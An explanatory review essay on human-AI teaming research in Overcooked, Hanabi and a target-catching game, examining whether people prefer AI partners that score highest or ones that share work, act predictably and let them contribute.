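# What people want from an AI teammate besides a high score

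## What does an AI partner maximise, and what might its human partner want besides?

Human-AI teaming is the study of tasks that a person and an AI agent carry out together, each choosing its own actions. The field draws on psychology, robotics and machine learning. The agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more reward next time. For an agent on a team, the reward is nearly always the team's task score, such as the number of soups delivered or points collected.

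The person in the team generally cares about the score too, but may also care about how much of the work falls to them, who decides which job they do, whether they can tell what the agent is about to do, and whether the team would have done worse without them. Training the agent on the score alone satisfies these preferences only where doing so raises the score.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from two cooperative games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, turned the commercial video game Overcooked into a small research version. Two cooks in a kitchen laid out as a grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players the same 20 points, whoever did the carrying. Later researchers often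 count soups instead of points. The cooks cannot stand on the same square, so they often get in each other's way. Of the five standard kitchens, Cramped Room makes collisions especially likely, while Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.

Hanabi is a card game, a kind of solitaire for a team of two to five. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. Players see everybody's cards except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

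- give a hint, which means naming a colour or a rank and pointing out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand, at the cost of one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which wins a token back;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit.

A full set of stacks scores 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, though some researchers let it keep its points. There are too few tokens to describe every card that matters, so good players infer intentions from hints. If a teammate chose to tell them about a card, they assume they can probably play it.

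### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

The easiest way to train an agent for either game is self-play, which means having the agent practise with copies of itself. Self-play had already produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, and Carroll and colleagues explain why it works there but fails in teams. In a two-player contest, an opponent who plays worse than expected can only help the program, whereas a teammate's unexpected move hurts the team. In their toy example, the agent heads for a branch worth 8 points because a perfect partner would meet it there, but the human partner turns the other way and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

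The unexpected move need not be a mistake, either. Agents that practise together settle on conventions, many of them arbitrary. In one kitchen with two pots, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so the agent would wait for someone to collect a soup while the person was filling the other pot.

Researchers measure how bad this gets through cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs and record the score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested a strong Hanabi method this way in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Its agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but another read it as "play your second card".

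Such agents lack zero-shot coordination, the ability to work with a new partner without practising together first. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, but a stranger can't know which, so picking randomly among the nine scores about 0.11 on average. Only the 0.9 lever stands out, and two strangers who both reason this way score 0.9. Hu and colleagues built the same idea into their Hanabi training. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points with the new agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

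That large improvement is measured in points. The research on zero-shot coordination changed the partners that an agent trains and plays with, but it mostly did not change what the agent maximises.

### Why the score became the objective

There are good practical reasons for this. The score comes with the game, so nobody has to design it or argue about it, and different laboratories can compare their results. It also takes almost no time to compute. The Hanabi program of Bard and colleagues takes about a tenth of a millisecond per turn, and one of their learning agents went through 20 billion steps of play, far more than a person could comment on. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, make the general point that direct human feedback during training is almost never practical with methods that need this much experience.

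Another argument is that the score already measures teamwork. Carroll and colleagues used total reward as a proxy for coordination ability, reasoning that a team in Overcooked cannot score highly without coordinating well. That seems generally right, but an agent strong enough to cook alone can score well while its human partner stands in a corner. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still states the goal in Overcooked as maximising the team's reward within a fixed time.

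Studies with people now often record more than the score. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), participants filled in questionnaires on workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction after each round. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants rated whether each agent adapted to them, acted consistently, seemed human-like, got in their way and frustrated them. But both groups were judging finished agents, and the second study's ratings did not cover how much of the work each partner did.

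### The common-payoff assumption

Behind the practice lies an assumption about the kind of game the team is playing. In a common-payoff game, as Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, define it, all players work towards a shared goal and receive the same reward. The agent's training objective then looks like this:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^AI, aₜ^H) ]

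Here sₜ is the state of the game at time t, the two a's are the actions of the AI partner and the human partner, γ is a discount on later rewards, and E is the average over chance outcomes. Both players share the same reward R, so a joint plan that earns more is better for both, and they have nothing to bargain over. Their only difficulty is coordination, since they may fail to find the best plan or fail to follow the same one.

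The rules of the game make this true of the points, but it may not be true of the people. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, point out that a standard way of training agents to work with strangers, by practice against a pool of self-play agents, rests on the unstated assumption that the human partner will optimise exactly the game's reward. In their counterexample, a kitchen accepts both onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every agent in the practice pool learned to cook onion soup, which is the efficient choice. A person who dislikes onions fetches tomatoes anyway, and the trained agent keeps adding onions to the same pot, which spoils the soup. Formal models call such a person's goal a hidden reward. Strouse and colleagues concede that their own method needs a known and fixed reward function,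 and that it may well produce poor partners if that function fits badly with how people approach the task.

Even people who care only about points may not want to maximise their average score. Bard and colleagues noticed, from an informal look at online Hanabi rooms, that players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. A score of 24 is nearly as good as 25 for an agent that maximises the average, but those players apparently don't think it's worth finishing the game for.

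### Ten soups or nine

A small example shows what follows if the person also values how the team reaches its score. Suppose a person and an agent in Overcooked can settle into either of two conventions. Under convention A the agent does nearly everything, and the team serves 10 soups, of which the agent serves 9 and the person 1. Under convention B they share the work and lose some time to it. The team serves 9 soups, 5 by the agent and 4 by the person. Let the person's utility be the score minus a penalty for the gap between the two contributions:

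U = score − w × (gap)

The weight w is the number of soups the person would give up to narrow the gap by one. Under A the gap is 8, so A is worth 10 − 8w. Under B the gap is 1, so B is worth 9 − w. The person prefers B when 9 − w exceeds 10 − 8w, which happens when w is greater than 1/7.

A weight of 1/7 is a mild dislike of imbalance. Someone with that weight would give up one soup only if doing so reduced the imbalance by more than seven soups' worth. The trade here reduces it by exactly seven, so they would be indifferent between A and B. At w = 1/2, a stronger but not unusual dislike, A is worth 6 and B is worth 8.5.

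A score-maximising agent steers to A whatever the value of w, because its reward doesn't include w. Better coordination doesn't help, because an agent with perfect zero-shot coordination would bring the team to A faster and more reliably. This person would be worse off with that agent than with a clumsier one that happened to end up at B.

The form of the utility is only illustrative. Nobody has shown that people subtract gaps in this way, and counting soups served is a crude measure of who did what because it ignores work such as fetching onions. A person could also choose B without caring about equality. Someone who is indifferent to the gap but gets a bonus of v from each soup they serve would value A at 10 + v and B at 9 + 4v, so they would prefer B if v exceeds 1/3. To distinguish this person from someone who dislikes the gap, an experimenter would need a third convention, such as one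 in which the person serves all 9 soups. Someone who likes serving would prefer it to B, while someone who dislikes the gap would prefer B.

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 short episodes of Overcooked with the same self-play agent and analysed data from 23 of the players. The team's score stayed roughly level throughout, which McDonald and Gonzalez attribute to the agent's ability to do most of the task alone. But the people made a growing share of the deliveries. They may have wanted to matter, found delivering more fun than fetching onions, or thought that their bonus of three cents per dish depended on who delivered it. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, and its results can't distinguish between these explanations. They do show that a team can get the same score with quite different divisions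 of labour.

### Four candidate objectives

Four things recur in the research as candidates for what people want besides the score.

- **Workload fairness** is how justly the team divides the work, whether one judges that by number of tasks, by effort, by ability or by some other stated standard.
- **Role autonomy** is the person's freedom to decide which part of the shared task to do.
- **Predictability** is how well the person can foresee what the partner will do next.
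- **Contribution** is the difference that the person's own actions make to the team's result, and feeling useful is the perception of that difference.

These wants overlap in practice. Moving from convention A to convention B divides the work more evenly, gives the person more to contribute, and may well leave them freer to pick their jobs. But an agent can also satisfy one want without the others. For example, a partner that always does the same nine-tenths of the work is perfectly predictable but leaves the person little to do.

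### For its own sake, or for the sake of the score

A person can want any of these things because it raises the score, which makes it an instrumental objective, or for its own sake, which makes it an intrinsic one. For example, someone who can predict the agent's next move can plan around it, avoid collisions and serve more soups. But they may also simply dislike working beside a partner they can't predict, and accept fewer soups to avoid it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) allow for both reasons in *Controllable Complementarity*. They describe the ability to anticipate a teammate as critical for team performance, and they also argue that people may seek a particular path to an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

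What an engineer should do depends on why people want predictability. If they want it only because it helps the team make more soups, then a score-maximising agent that trains with realistic enough partners should learn the right amount on its own, and adding predictability to the reward would at best speed up the learning. If they want it for its own sake, the agent must sometimes give up a soup to provide it, and getting better at maximising the score won't teach it to do that.

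Ordinary preference data often can't separate a liking for a high score from a liking for how an agent plays. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three agents. The agent that scored highest with them, averaging 476 points against 370 and 356 for the others, was also the favourite of 48 people. They may have liked the points, or some quality of its play that also produced the points. Comparing agents with similar scores is more informative, and Strouse and colleagues happened to have such a comparison. Two of their agents did not differ significantly in soups delivered with human partners, yet people clearly preferred the one whose training partner imitated human play (p = 0.003). Something other than the number of soups seems to have mattered, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish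 that the scores were equal, and the result doesn't identify what else mattered.

The clearest test of whether people value fairness or predictability for its own sake is to offer them a partner that is fairer or more predictable but lowers the team's score by a known number of soups, and see whether they still choose it. Even then, a person might accept a loss today because they expect a predictable partner to earn more over many later games, in which case the preference would still be a means to a higher score.

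Experiments also shape what participants want, to some extent. *CooT* (2025) instructed participants to serve as many orders as they could and showed them the score as they played. A participant who takes such an instruction seriously may set aside a wish for a fairer share that they would act on in their own kitchen.

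## Do people prefer the AI partner that scores highest?

People usually, but not always, prefer the AI partner that scores highest. In Overcooked, the agents that score highest with human partners also tend to be the best liked. In Hanabi, scores and preferences are much less closely linked. In one early Hanabi experiment, people clearly preferred one of two agents whose scores did not differ significantly.

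### A favourite without a winner

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the strongest rule-based agent at the time, SmartBot, with the strongest learned agent, Other-Play. A programmer wrote SmartBot's rules by hand and included conventions common among human players. Hu and colleagues had already tested Other-Play with members of a board game club, but they recorded only the score, from one game with each agent tested. Siu and colleagues recorded the score and also asked people what they thought of their partners. They expected Other-Play to do better on both measures.

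Twenty-nine adults played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the experimenters balanced which agent came first. After each game the participants rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale, including one about whether they felt comfortable playing with the agent. At the end they answered eight questions comparing the two agents. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer got another $50.

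The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). But scores in Hanabi depend heavily on the deck, and the experimenters did not match the decks between agents. With so few players, they could also easily have missed a difference of a point or two.

The direct comparisons were much less even. Participants preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game. They split only on mental workload, and their comments suggest that some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. After several wasted hints, one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

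The ratings after each game show that the dislike of Other-Play came mostly from experienced players. The 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 scored Other-Play lower than the 10 others did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups did not differ significantly about SmartBot. The less experienced players rated the two agents much alike. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, which stops working when a partner's hints don't have their usual meaning. That is plausible, but ten less experienced players is a small group to base it on.

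Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far higher with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of perfect. Their totals over three games were 57 with Other-Play against 28 with SmartBot, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35. All three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot. Two of them had played with Other-Play first, so practice can't explain their higher scores with it. Siu and colleagues selected these cases for their high scores, and three cases are weak evidence about people in general.

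They may still have been considering performance, but they were judging it by something other than the final score. Across all the games, agreement that the team was playing well had a correlation of only about 0.28 with the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of how well the agent itself was playing did not correlate significantly with the score.

### Eight agents and 241 players

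With only two agents, any difference between them could explain the preference. In 2025, Siu and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 241 participants and eight agents. They looked for properties of an agent that researchers can measure without human players and that predict how people will rate it. If such properties exist, engineers could add them to the training reward.

Three of the agents follow fixed rules: SmartBot, the weaker HolmesBot, and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. Other-Play appears again, along with Any-Play, which learned by practising with deliberately varied partners. The last three are the first-, second- and fourth-level versions of off-belief learning, a method that discourages private conventions. The first-level version comes close to acting only on what the game reveals, without inferring why its partner made a move. The second-level version plays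 as if its partner were the first-level version.

Each participant played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another, and the first game in each set was practice. Pay depended on the score much more than in 2021. Participants received $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score, up to $30 in total. After each set they rated the agent, and Siu and colleagues summed six of the answers into a teamwork rating with a stated range of 0 to 35. The six items cover good teamwork, how well the person and agent understood each other, trust, predictability and how well the team would do in future. None covers whether the person liked playing with the agent, so the rating only approximates a measure of preference.

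The table gives the correlation between the teamwork rating and most of the measures that they tried.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | – | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
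| Variety of action-and-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Dependence of each move on the one before (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

RandomBot strongly affects these figures. It averages about one point with a copy of itself, and people rated it lowest, so including it mainly shows that people dislike a hopeless partner. The right-hand column is more relevant to someone choosing among agents that can actually play. There, the score a person achieved with an agent accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. On the fitted line, ten more points per game go with only two more points of teamwork rating.

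An agent's score with unrelated agents was an even worse predictor of people's ratings. Researchers often use this kind of cross-play as a stand-in for playing with people, assuming an agent that can cope with many unfamiliar programs should also cope with an unfamiliar person. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest average scores, 16.4 and 16.1 points, but people rated both low. Siu and colleagues caution that the measure depends heavily on which programs are in the pool.

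The off-belief agents, by contrast, were among the best rated. People can like a learned agent better than a hand-written one, so the 2021 result was about Other-Play rather than learned agents in general. The off-belief agents also scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did. In that comparison, people preferred the partners that scored higher in games with humans.

The 2025 paper reports that SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable teamwork ratings, and wrongly presents this as agreeing with the 2021 study. In 2021 the two agents' scores were comparable, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. The new ratings therefore partly fail to reproduce that preference, possibly because the mix of players was different. About two-thirds of the 2021 participants rated their experience above 5 out of 7, whereas only 93 of the 241 participants in 2025 rated theirs at 4 or higher,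 and many had never played. The novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents alike. The 2025 paper leaves a breakdown by experience to future work, so this explanation is still a guess.

### Moves that look like mistakes

A partner's individual moves may predict its rating better than the final score does. In game theory, a move is dominated if some other move would leave the player better off whatever everyone else does. Siu and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, because people can't calculate much further, and counted two kinds of dominated move. One is discarding a card the player knows is playable. If the red stack has reached 2 and the agent knows it holds a red 3, discarding that card gives up a certain point. The other is playing a card the player knows is unplayable, which loses the team a life and gains nothing.

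Agents that discarded playable cards more often got lower ratings. With RandomBot excluded, Siu and colleagues estimated a drop of 9 rating points for every extra percentage point of such moves. Each of the seven remaining agents made this mistake on no more than about 0.5% of its turns in games with other programs, so the fitted line falls by about 4.5 points over their range.

The relationship between how often an agent plays unplayable cards and how highly people rate it depends on which agents are included. Across all eight, agents that made this mistake more often were rated higher, which makes no sense as a preference. The relationship disappears without RandomBot and turns negative when HolmesBot is also excluded. Siu and colleagues explain that these two agents lose so early that they rarely know enough about a card to make this mistake. The explanation is reasonable, but they reached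 it after seeing the data, and excluding both agents leaves only six.

Siu and colleagues got better evidence by adding a button to the screen, labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". They told participants to click it whenever a move seemed questionable, gave no examples, and explained that clicking would not change how the agent played. Of the clicks that followed a discard, 13% were for throwing away a card known to be playable. Of those that followed a played card, 43% were for a card known to be unplayable. In games between programs, agents other than RandomBot make either mistake on roughly 1% of their turns or fewer, so people do seem to notice these mistakes, though most complaints about discards were about something else. The comparison is rough because it sets a share of clicks against a share of turns. Siu and colleagues also don't separate the clicks by agent, and many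 may have been about RandomBot's moves.

A player can dislike dominated moves and still care about the score. Both moves waste points or lives. A player who sees one has good reason to doubt the partner, even if lucky draws follow and the game ends with 20 points. The player is judging the partner's decisions, which may predict future scores better than three results do in a game with this much luck.

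People can also misjudge decisions. Siu and colleagues cite move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol at Go. Observers first took it for a mistake and later saw it as the move that won the game. In a cooperative game, a partner might lose trust in the agent before seeing the benefit of such a move. The researchers suggest training agents to avoid moves that look dominated but aren't, or telling people about such moves beforehand.

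### How much eight agents can show

The other measures that beat the human score, such as variety of action, have a weakness that the number of participants hides. Siu and colleagues computed variety as entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the agent's moves that are of type x, and two-player Hanabi has 20 types of move. An agent that always made the same type of move would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 20 equally often would have an entropy of about 3. The researchers calculated entropy once for each agent, from its games with other programs, so everyone who played with SmartBot has the same entropy value for it. The 241 participants gave two ratings each, 482 in total, but these ratings can be compared with only eight entropy values, or seven without RandomBot.

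The published p-values treat the ratings as independent. For entropy across all eight agents, the correlation is −0.086 with a p-value of 0.060, which is the p-value that 482 independent pairs of numbers would give. That is close to the right sample size for asking how people rate these particular agents, but for asking whether people generally prefer agents with more varied actions, the sample size is the number of agents. With seven agents, a correlation between entropy and average rating would have to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, even before allowing for the number of measures tested. The correlation might well be that strong, because disagreement among people who played with the same agent weakens a correlation computed over individual ratings, but we can't determine this from the published figures.

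The sample is effectively smaller than seven, because three of the agents were trained by the same method, off-belief learning. These three have the highest entropies, from 2.76 to 2.82, while the others range from 2.56 to 2.74. They also have the greatest variety of action-and-response pairs, and their moves depend least on the move before. They were also among the best rated, so anything peculiar to off-belief learning would correlate with the ratings. People may have liked the variety, but they may just as well have liked partners that took hints at face value.

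Siu and colleagues propose using the correlations to help decide how much weight each measure should get in an agent's reward. Doing that with entropy is risky, because RandomBot has the highest entropy of all, at 2.91, and the worst ratings. The researchers acknowledge a related problem, that people on a production line might want a partner that repeats the same action all day.

The comparison between human score and the other measures is also uneven. Siu and colleagues find it surprising that an agent's average score with other programs can predict a person's rating better than the score the agent achieved with that person. Without RandomBot, this holds only for scores with programs of the same kind (a correlation of 0.23, against 0.20 for the human score), and the 0.23 covers only the five learned agents. An agent's score with a copy of itself then predicts ratings less well than the human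 score does. The average also comes from many games and the human score from only three, so luck affects the average much less. A fairer test would use each agent's average score across all its human partners.

### Overcooked, where score and preference mostly agree

The strongest contrary evidence is the first experiment in McDonald and Gonzalez's *Controllable Complementarity*. They compared an ordinary self-play agent with one whose training rewards varied, so that it had practised both seeking and avoiding jobs such as delivering soup. Fifty-nine people recruited online played a 45-second round with one agent, then another in the same kitchen with the other agent, and said which partner they preferred. They did this twice in each of the five standard kitchens. The varied-reward agent's settings stayed at neutral and were hidden from the players, so they were just comparing two partners.

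In four of the five kitchens, the agent with the varied training delivered significantly more dishes with its human partners and received most of the choices. The exception was Forced Coordination, the kitchen that separates the cooks. McDonald and Gonzalez attribute this to the training. They varied the rewards for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it, but in that kitchen only the cook on the right can do any of these, so varying the rewards could not produce diverse behaviour on both sides of the counter.

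The preference disappeared where the score advantage did, as we would expect if people were choosing by score. But this doesn't prove that they were. Where the varied training didn't produce a better scorer, it may also not have produced a partner that felt any different. For instance, an agent that gets out of the way is both more productive and more pleasant to work with. In the second experiment, which was mainly about control, people also reported more enjoyment after higher-scoring rounds.

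Later studies on this question mostly point the same way. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, participants played with agents from six training methods in two kitchens. The method that earned the most points with them also got the best ratings for adapting to the player, causing little frustration and staying out of the way. This agreement is unsurprising, because the ratings describe behaviour that makes soup faster. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, the top scorer was also most people's favourite.

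Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested three agents with 30 people, ten playing alone with the agent and twenty playing in pairs with it. Their method rewards an agent for actions that make a useful response from a teammate more likely. It significantly outscored both rivals in one of the three kitchens for single players, with 251 points against 217 and 174, and in a different kitchen for pairs. Score was their primary outcome. They conclude from their questionnaires that people still trusted machine teammates less than human ones, and that better performance alone may not close the gap. Because that finding compares machines with people, it doesn't establish whether people liked the highest-scoring agent best of the three.

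The pair of agents that Strouse and colleagues tested is an exception among the Overcooked studies. People clearly preferred one agent even though there was no clear gap in score, as in the 2021 Hanabi study. Nearly all the Overcooked studies where score and preference agree involve a clear gap. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, since people could follow the score when it differs noticeably and decide on other grounds when it doesn't. Three Hanabi players don't fit this explanation, because they disliked an agent that helped them double or nearly double their points or, in one case, gain twenty.

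The games differ as well. In McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, people played two rounds of equal length back to back in the same kitchen, and they could see a bad partner getting in their way. In Hanabi, the score can vary a lot with the deck, and a partner can reach a good total through moves that seem absurd at the time.

### What a weak correlation means

The correlation of 0.20 between people's ratings of a partner and their scores doesn't measure how much they care about points, because the scores also depended on the cards and the person's own skill. Suppose people cared only about how well a partner would score in the long run, and judged this perfectly. If the choice of partner accounted for 25% of the variation in three-game scores, their ratings would still correlate with their scores at only 0.5. If it accounted for 4%, the correlation would be 0.2, which is what Siu and colleagues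 found. The true share is probably larger than 4%, given how differently these agents play, so the cards and people's skill are unlikely to explain all of the weak correlation, though they could explain a good part of it.

Differences between players can also weaken the correlation between scores and ratings. In the 2021 study, more experienced players tended to score slightly higher, and they rated Other-Play more harshly. Pooling experts and novices therefore adds people with high scores and low ratings, which makes the score look less important than it may have been to either group.

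A weak correlation also doesn't show that people want fairness, predictability or anything else for its own sake. But the Hanabi results do undermine a common engineering shortcut, which is to pick the agent that scores best with other programs and assume people will like it best. Of the eight agents, Other-Play and Any-Play scored highest with unrelated programs, but people scored lower with them than with the off-belief agents and also rated them lower.

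The score an agent earns with real people can still help an engineer choose between finished agents. At least in Overcooked, people have usually preferred an agent that scores much higher than another. When two agents have similar scores, the score doesn't help the engineer choose, but people have still shown preferences strong enough to matter.

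## Do people need to feel that they contribute?

An agent can be so good at a task that its human partner has nothing useful to do. If people mind this, it would help explain why they sometimes turn down an agent that scores well. The best evidence that they mind comes from a game about catching moving targets, but much of it could also be explained more simply by people disliking a partner that gets in their way.

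### A game with five partners

In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025), a person and an AI agent try to earn as many points as possible as a team in a circular arena. Targets worth between 0 and 15 points drift across the arena in straight lines. The person clicks on a target and the computer steers their square along the best path to it, so the person only has to decide what to chase. Whoever reaches a target first gets its points, and the target disappears. A cross-hair marks the target each player is chasing. The screen shows the team's score and each player's score.

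Players can't make more targets appear by working faster. When somebody catches a target, the program releases a new one only when the caught target would have left the arena. So when the agent takes a point, the person often loses the chance to get it, especially when there are few targets. The researchers ran the game with limits of 5 and 15 targets at a time.

All five agents use the same planner, which considers every sequence of up to three catches and picks the most valuable. They differ in what they leave to the person:

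- The Ignorant agent plans as if it were alone. It has no information about which target the person has clicked, so it may chase the same one.
- The Omit agent knows which target the person is heading for and works out which others they will hit on the way. It leaves all of these out of its plan, and updates the list whenever the person clicks on something new.
- The Divide agent follows Omit's rule and also keeps to the half of the arena that the person isn't in. The dividing line moves as the person moves.
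- The Delay agent follows Omit's rule but pauses after each catch, for about as long as the person has recently been taking to choose a new target.
- The Bottom-Feeder agent follows Omit's rule but goes for the least valuable targets, which leaves the best ones to the person.

Mayer and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the 287 who gave complete answers. Everyone received $5. Each person played one three-minute round with each of two agents, drawn from a set of five. They then rated both agents on eight statements, chose the one they preferred to play with, and explained the choice in writing. They did this once with few targets and once with many. The same two agents had different colours the second time, so that people would judge them afresh. The five agents make ten possible pairs, so only about 29 people compared any particular pair.

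### Popular and unpopular partners

The Ignorant agent earned more points for itself than any other agent, and people earned the fewest when they played with it. With few targets, its teams had the highest average score, and Omit's teams came a close second. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose each agent.

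| Agent | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

People who compared Ignorant and Omit directly chose Omit 82% of the time with few targets and 71% with many. The two agents plan in the same way and at the same speed, and their teams score about the same, but Omit avoids whatever target the person is already going after. This comparison is better controlled than the ones in Hanabi and Overcooked, where the agents differed in many ways at once.

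It is harder to say why people like Omit. When Omit leaves a target alone, it spares the person a wasted trip and lets them score points that the Ignorant agent would have taken. The extra points would appeal to someone who wants to contribute, but someone who just hates having things taken from them would like Omit as much.

### The gap between the scores

Mayer and colleagues favour the idea that people want to contribute. They base this on a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that here predicts each choice from the differences between the two agents. They entered five measures from the game: the person's score, the agent's score, how often the players' paths crossed, score inequality and steals. Score inequality is the size of the gap between the two scores, whichever is higher. A steal is when the agent catches a target the person was already pursuing.

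Mayer and colleagues judged each measure with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit with an effect and without it. A value of 10 is strong evidence for the effect, and a value near 1 favors neither possibility. The Bayes factor for score inequality was 7 with few targets and 272 with many, and in both cases people tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own. The Bayes factors for the person's score and the agent's score, taken separately, were all between 0.7 and 1.5. The researchers conclude from this that people's preferences did not depend on how well the person or the agent performed.

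That conclusion is too strong. Bayes factors near 1 mean that the data didn't settle the matter, and the estimates are very uncertain. With few targets, the effect of either player's score could plausibly be larger in magnitude than the best estimate for steals, the strongest effect among the game measures. Someone who cared about the team's total would give positive weight to both players' points, and the estimates for both are positive, with few targets and with many. The experiment does show that a high team score wasn't enough to win people over to the Ignorant agent, but it leaves open how much they otherwise cared about the score.

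There is also a problem with treating inequality as something separate from the two scores. Write H for the person's score and A for the agent's. Then

inequality = |H − A|

and whenever the agent is ahead, this is simply A − H. If the agent had won every game, anyone who knew the two scores would already know the inequality, and no amount of data could separate a dislike of the gap from a liking for one's own points combined with a dislike of the agent's. The separate effect that Mayer and colleagues report therefore depends on the games in which the person was ahead.

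Suppose a person scores 40 when teamed with one agent, which scores 60, and 45 when teamed with a second, which scores 55. Someone who dislikes unequal scores would prefer the second agent, but so would someone who wants to contribute more or someone who hates losing. Researchers could distinguish the first person from the other two by adding a third agent that scores 40 to the person's 60. Someone who dislikes unequal scores would like the third agent less than the second, because the gap is 20 points instead of 10, while the other two would like it more.

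Mayer and colleagues did find that people minded the gap less when they were ahead than when they were behind. This counts against a dislike of inequality as such, and suggests that people mostly objected to being outscored. (Whether equal scores are even the right standard of fairness between a slow player and a fast one is a separate question.)

People probably led mostly in games with the Bottom-Feeder, since it deliberately chased the targets worth least. With many targets, people scored higher with it than with any other agent. But they rated it less competent than all the others, and 84% of those who compared it with Omit chose Omit. A partner that spends three minutes collecting low-value targets while valuable ones drift past is annoying whether or not the scores are equal. The agent furthest ahead of the person stole targets, and the one furthest behind was probably the Bottom-Feeder,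 which seemed incompetent. If people disliked both agents for those reasons, the model would still show a preference for equal scores.

The display may have added to the effect. Mayer and colleagues showed the person's and the agent's scores side by side throughout the game, which encourages people to compare them even if the instructions are about the team. Many cooperative games, including the usual versions of Overcooked, show only the team's total. Without the display, a person who is 30 points behind might not know or care. A version of the game that hid the individual scores would show how much of the effect depends on people seeing them.

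### Stolen targets

When targets are scarce, interference explains people's choices at least as well as inequality does. With few targets, the Bayes factor for steals was above 8,000, and their estimated effect was more than twice that of inequality. With many targets, the Bayes factor fell to 2.5, which is inconclusive. This difference makes sense if people mind wasted effort, because losing a target matters more when there are only four others.

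A steal also changes the scores, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. If the agent takes a 10-point target that the person would have caught, the team's total stays the same, but the person has 10 points fewer and the agent has 10 more, which widens an existing gap by 20 points. The steal also leaves the person in the wrong part of the arena. To separate these effects, the model estimates the effect of steals at a given level of inequality, but this works only roughly when the agent that steals most also wins by the largest margin.

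Participants' comments are mostly about teamwork, and they often describe the Ignorant agent as a rival. One person complained that a bot "felt like it was competing against me". Another preferred a partner that stayed in a different part of the arena because they felt less crowded. These comments fit the interference explanation well, though someone who felt shut out of the game might also call the agent a competitor.

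Comparing Delay with Omit is a better test, because both agents follow the same rule about the person's targets, so a preference for one over the other should have little to do with stealing. With few targets, people scored more points with Delay than with any other agent. Omit's teams scored more in total than Delay's, so people must also have earned a larger share of the points with Delay. If people mainly wanted to contribute, they should have preferred Delay, but 77% of those who compared the two chose Omit. With many targets, 65% chose Omit.

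This is fairly good evidence that a bigger contribution was not what people wanted most, though they may still have valued contributing. Delay's pauses may have looked like a fault, and its teams scored lower, so people may have liked contributing more, but not enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Either way, engineers who slow an agent down so that people can keep up shouldn't expect gratitude.

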